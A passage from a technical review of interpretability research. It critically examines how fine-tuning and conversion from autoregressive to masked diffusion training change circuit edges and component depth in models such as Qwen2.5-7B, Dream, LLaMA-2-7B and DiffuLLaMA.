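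The first sum can have either sign even when both tasks use exactly the same weights, because it depends on whether fine-tuning on the first task moves those weights in a direction that suits the second. Take two such weights, with $g = (1, 1)$. Moving them by $(0.1, 0.1)$ raises the first sum by 0.2, moving them by $(-0.1, -0.1)$ lowers it by 0.2, and moving them by $(0.1, -0.1)$ leaves it at zero.

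Similar amounts of overlap in important edges accompanied a large gain in one comparison and a large reported loss in another. After GPT-2 was fine-tuned on the KDE4 translations, 47% of its important edges overlapped with those for the Tatoeba translations, and its Tatoeba score rose by 206%. After it was fine-tuned on SST-2, 42% overlapped with those for KDE4, and its KDE4 score changed by 71%, which the paper treats as a loss.

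Li and colleagues tested whether shared components cause the damage by freezing them and fine-tuning the rest of the network on the first task. Performance on the second task was better than with ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they tried with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B. The gains ranged from 2.05%, for sentiment after training on translation, to 84.34%, for translation after training on question answering.

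This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it lacks two controls. The first is a comparison with freezing random components of the same total size. That might also help, because freezing any large part of a network limits how far training can move it from the base model, and the frozen part here could be very large, since one component can be a layer's entire MLP. The second is a measure of performance on the first task. If the partly frozen model learned that task less well, it may have kept the second task because it learned less.

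Researchers could test this disagreement by fine-tuning all the weights in two copies of one base model, each on a different task. They would score the edges and the individual weights in both copies on the same prompts, then check whether overlap in edges or overlap in weights better predicts how much performance each copy loses on the other's task. Scores that keep their sign would probably predict this loss better than either kind of overlap.

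### New and reused mechanisms

If two fine-tuned versions of a model both strengthen the base model's mechanisms rather than build new ones, their important units should largely coincide. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a 2024 study of entity tracking, is the usual reference for this kind of reuse. In that study, patching the outputs of a group of attention heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's level.

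*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines a more drastic kind of further training. An autoregressive model writes from left to right, using only the text so far. A masked diffusion model starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps, and it can use the text on both sides. Developers can make a masked diffusion model by continuing to train an autoregressive one. Kong and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-7B with its descendant Dream, and the base model LLaMA-2-7B with its descendant DiffuLLaMA.

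The researchers compared the models on four tasks. In two of them, the earlier text determines the answer: naming who receives an object, and continuing a sentence with a later year than the one given. The other two depend on the whole sequence. Countdown asks for an expression that reaches a target number, such as 6 × (8 − 4) for 24, and infilling asks for a phrase that fits the text before and after a gap. For each model and task, the researchers scored edges using integrated gradients on the activations and kept the top 1,000.

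Two lists of 1,000 edges with a Jaccard overlap of $J$ share $2{,}000J/(1+J)$ edges. The table gives this count and the average layer of the important components, weighted by their scores.

| Task | Pair | Jaccard overlap | Shared edges | Average layer, base | Average layer, descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
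| Later year | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that training keeps the old mechanism where it still suits the task and reorganises it where the task needs the whole sequence. The average layers in the table fit this conclusion. They fall by about 9 to 12 for Countdown and infilling, and by much less, or not at all, for the other two.

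The overlaps fit this account less well. In the Qwen pair, the two models share more edges for infilling, supposedly the reorganised task, than for naming the recipient. Some edges also survive for Countdown, where DiffuLLaMA's list of 1,000 shares 62 with its base model's. Two random lists of that length would share fewer than one on average, since LLaMA-2-7B has about 1.6 million possible edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately.

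Comparing whole components gives a different result again. For naming the recipient, the top 100 heads and MLPs of Qwen and Dream have an overlap of 0.105, or 19 shared components. Chance alone would give about 12, since Qwen2.5-7B has 812 heads and MLPs. In the LLaMA pair, the overlap is 0.124 for both naming the recipient and infilling. A claim that a mechanism survived can therefore depend on whether it is based on edges or components.

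Edge overlap can also depend on the corrupted prompts. When Kong and colleagues used a harder corruption for the task of naming the recipient, the overlap was 0.390, far above both figures in the table. The average layers changed little, so depth is the more dependable measure for that task.

For infilling, however, even the depth result varies between runs. Dream's figure of 3.8 comes from a run with three filling-in steps. In a separate check on the Qwen pair, Dream's average layer was 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four, only about 3 layers earlier than the base. That shift is smaller than the 4.3 layers for the later-year task, which is supposed to preserve the old mechanism. Countdown is therefore the only task with consistently strong evidence of reorganisation.

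Kong and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the network. On the task of naming the recipient, removing the shared edges reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. This is good evidence that the shared edges matter if the unshared edges also came from the top 1,000. If the unshared edges came from the whole network, most would have been irrelevant to the task anyway. It is unclear from the description which set was used.

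For Countdown, disabling selected parts of layers 2 to 8 in a diffusion model reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, compared with 89.4% for the controls. The direction of this result is clear, but the initial accuracy of 91.2% is puzzling. The two diffusion models solve only 47.7% and 32.2% of the full set of problems, and they should by definition solve all the examples selected for the analysis.

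Kong and colleagues analysed only problems that both the base model, Qwen, and its descendant, Dream, solve. This makes the comparison cleaner but limits what the study can show about new mechanisms. Of the 2,500 Countdown problems, Qwen solves about 590 and Dream about 1,190, with 507 solved by both. The analysis leaves out the nearly 700 problems that only Dream solves, which are the most likely to involve new mechanisms.

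The entity-tracking and diffusion results are compatible. The models in the entity-tracking study still predicted the next token from the text before it, so they could still use the mechanism they had before fine-tuning. Dream and DiffuLLaMA learned a new objective and began to read text in both directions, and Kong and colleagues do not separate the effects of these changes from those of the new training data. Models A and B, the maths and programming models, are much closer to the entity-tracking case. They probably share many of the mechanisms that Llama-3.1-8B already had, but neither study tested this by comparing two fine-tuned versions of one model with each other.
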